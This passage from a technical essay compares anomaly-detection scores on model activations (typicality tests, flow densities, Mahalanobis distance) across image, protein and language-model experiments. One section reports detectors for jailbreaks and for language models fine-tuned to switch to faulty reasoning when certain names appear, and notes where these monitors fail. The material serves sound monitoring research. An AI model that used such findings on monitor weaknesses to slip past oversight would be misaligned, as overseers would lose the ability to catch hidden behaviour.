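Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued for a third view in 2021, that the models estimate the density badly. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) recount this view in *The Signal in the Noise*. A larger GLP trained on more activations might improve the estimates, but *Machine Learning* (2025), a review with examples from particle physics, warns that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good anomaly detection. One reason is that density depends on the coordinates. Stretching the space around some ordinary activations lowers their density without making them less ordinary.

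### Testing for typicality

A simple fix is to flag densities that are too high as well as too low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) compares an input's log density with the usual values for the training distribution. In the Gaussian example, the log density of real samples varies by only about 45 nats, so the origin's log density is 45 standard deviations from the usual value and easy to spot. One could likewise measure how far an activation's diffusion loss is from the average loss on ordinary activations.

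This test still relies on a single number, so it can miss unusual vectors. For example, the vector (64, 0, 0, …, 0) has exactly the typical length and therefore a typical density, but a Gaussian would practically never produce it. Bomatter and colleagues can catch such cases by running a flow-matching model backwards, from an image to the noise it would have come from. If the image is ordinary and the model is accurate, the resulting numbers should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. They check this with the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares the distribution of the numbers with a bell curve, and a second statistic that measures repeating patterns. An image's score is the more extreme of its two results, each expressed as a percentile among ordinary images.

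The table gives the AUC for separating ordinary from foreign images. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces.

| Training images | Foreign images | Density | Typicality | Bomatter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
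| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

An AUC of 0.105 is much worse than guessing, because density ranks most of the house numbers as more normal than the photographs. The typicality test fixes the worst failures but does poorly where the two sets' densities overlap. The new method does better, though its AUC of 0.671 on faces is still weak. It also wrongly flags ordinary photographs with large plain backgrounds.

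GLP is also a flow-matching model, so researchers could run it backwards and apply the Anderson–Darling test directly. The second statistic would probably be less useful, because it depends on the order of the numbers, which is arbitrary in an activation. *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space* (2026) applies a similar test to sequences of measurements and can find anomalies even where the density is high. A version for activations could test consecutive tokens together, but it would need to model how each activation depends on the earlier ones, which GLP does not do.

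### Activations instead of pixels

If flows fail on images because they learn to copy neighbouring pixels, they might do better on activations, which have no such neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by passing images through EfficientNet, an image classifier, and training flows on its 1,792 internal features. Flows trained on features of faces or house numbers distinguished their training set from each of the other two sets with AUCs close to 1. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 features no longer assigned higher density to house numbers, but separated them from CIFAR-10 with an AUC of only 0.73. Modelling features therefore removed most of the problem, at least for sets of images that differ as obviously as faces and house numbers.

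The usual score for activations is simpler than a flow. The Mahalanobis distance is

$$M(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of some reference activations. It measures how many standard deviations $a$ is from the mean along each principal component, then combines the results as if they were the sides of a right-angled box. The log density of a Gaussian equals $-M^2/2$ plus a constant, so this is the density score of the prior that corresponds to PCA, and a natural baseline for any learned density.

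Several groups use distance to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks the distance from harmless reference activations as the model writes its answer. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures the distance to known safe and known unsafe prompts, and flags a prompt as unfamiliar if it is far from both. Because *AdaptiveGuard* flags only large distances, it would miss an activation unusually close to a mean. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) provides evidence that jailbreaks stand out, reporting an average distance of 0.333 between normal and jailbreak prompts, compared with 0.167 among normal prompts. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) uses angles instead, because distance depends on both an activation's direction and its length, and length grows from layer to layer. GLP standardises activations, which removes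 the growth across layers, but an activation's length within a layer would still affect its loss.

### A learned density against a Gaussian

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compare several of these scores on the same activations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contains a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contains a name from another, such as Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced this set-up and applied the Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of probes at every layer.

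Johnston and colleagues gave their detectors only easy questions with Alice-like names as trusted examples. They then tested whether the detectors could tell Alice-like from Bob-like prompts on hard questions with new names. The table gives AUCs for Llama, averaged over layers.

| Score | All tasks | Addition only |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.762 | 1.000 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.741 | 0.925 |
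| Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output | 0.737 | 0.994 |
| Number of active SAE features absent from the trusted examples | 0.737 | 0.998 |
| Mahalanobis distance on SAE features, ignoring covariances | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| Density under the flow | 0.581 | 0.475 |

The learned density does worst, and on addition it is no better than guessing, although a detector that uses the same flow's output is almost perfect. The local outlier factor does best and requires no trained network. It compares how crowded the trusted examples are around an activation with how crowded they are around its neighbours.

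The flow's density is at a disadvantage here because Johnston and colleagues trained the flow on the original Llama, before fine-tuning, while the other scores use the trusted examples as their reference. The density measures whether an activation is unusual for the original model, and both kinds of prompt may be about equally unusual by that standard. GLP's loss would have the same weakness, since GLP learns from general web text. Comparing the two Mahalanobis scores is fairer because both use the trusted examples. Passing activations through the flow first helped on addition, multiplication and modular addition, but made no difference on average.

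No score worked on every task. On Llama, the detectors averaged about 0.9 or higher on each type of arithmetic. They averaged 0.53 on judging sentiment and 0.49 on questions about city populations, even though the model had learned both ways of answering them. Detection was generally easier on Mistral, where the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816. The methods tended to succeed and fail together, and the results for the Mahalanobis distance and the count of new SAE features had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. A more flexible density may not help much if the two kinds of prompt produce nearly the same activations.

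A high score can also have a cause unrelated to faulty reasoning. When the prompts used only the names Alice and Bob, detection was easier on most tasks, probably because the detectors responded to the unfamiliar name rather than the faulty reasoning. An unusual activation justifies a closer look but does not show that the model is doing anything wrong, and a model can also make mistakes when its activations are ordinary.

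### Discarding bad protein candidates

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest practical success for a density prior over activations, which they use to discard badly steered proteins. They feed each finished protein back into ESM-2-650M and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of its activations at a middle layer, ignoring covariances and averaging over residues. Each activation has 1,280 entries, so the expected squared distance is 1,280 if every entry has its natural mean and variance.

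Stronger steering lowered this number, in one experiment from 1,232 to about 600, which is close to the 604 that random strings of amino acids score. The damaged proteins had activations closer to the average than natural ones do, much like the origin in the Gaussian example. Under the Gaussian that defines the score, their log density is about 316 nats higher per residue, so a filter that kept the candidates with the highest density would have chosen the worst proteins.

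Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a protein only if its score is at least

$$1280-\sqrt{2\times1280}\approx 1229$$

which is one standard deviation below the expected value for a single residue. At a fixed steering strength, this raised ESMFold's average confidence in the structure from 0.40 to 0.65 for proteins steered towards solubility, and from 0.45 to 0.63 for those steered towards heat stability. The predicted properties improved too, with solubility rising from 0.40 to 0.49 and melting temperature from 56.8 to 63.6 °C. The filter also raised structural confidence, by 0.14 to 0.18, when they guided the proteins with a property predictor's gradient instead of a steering vector.

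However, the filter discards most candidates, keeping 16% of the first group and 20% of the second. It would also reject a large share of the proteins generated without steering, which average 1,226, just below the threshold. And it cannot catch activations that are too far from the average, because it has no upper limit.

They also trained a flow on the same activations and compared its exact density with the simple score on 4,400 proteins. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.82. The flow takes about 3 seconds per protein and 1.3 gigabytes of storage, while the simple score takes 34 milliseconds and 10 kilobytes. Agreement varied within single steering settings, so the two scores would not always keep the same proteins, and we cannot tell from a correlation which would keep the better ones. However, the means and variances already provide most of the information needed to separate badly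 collapsed proteins from natural ones.
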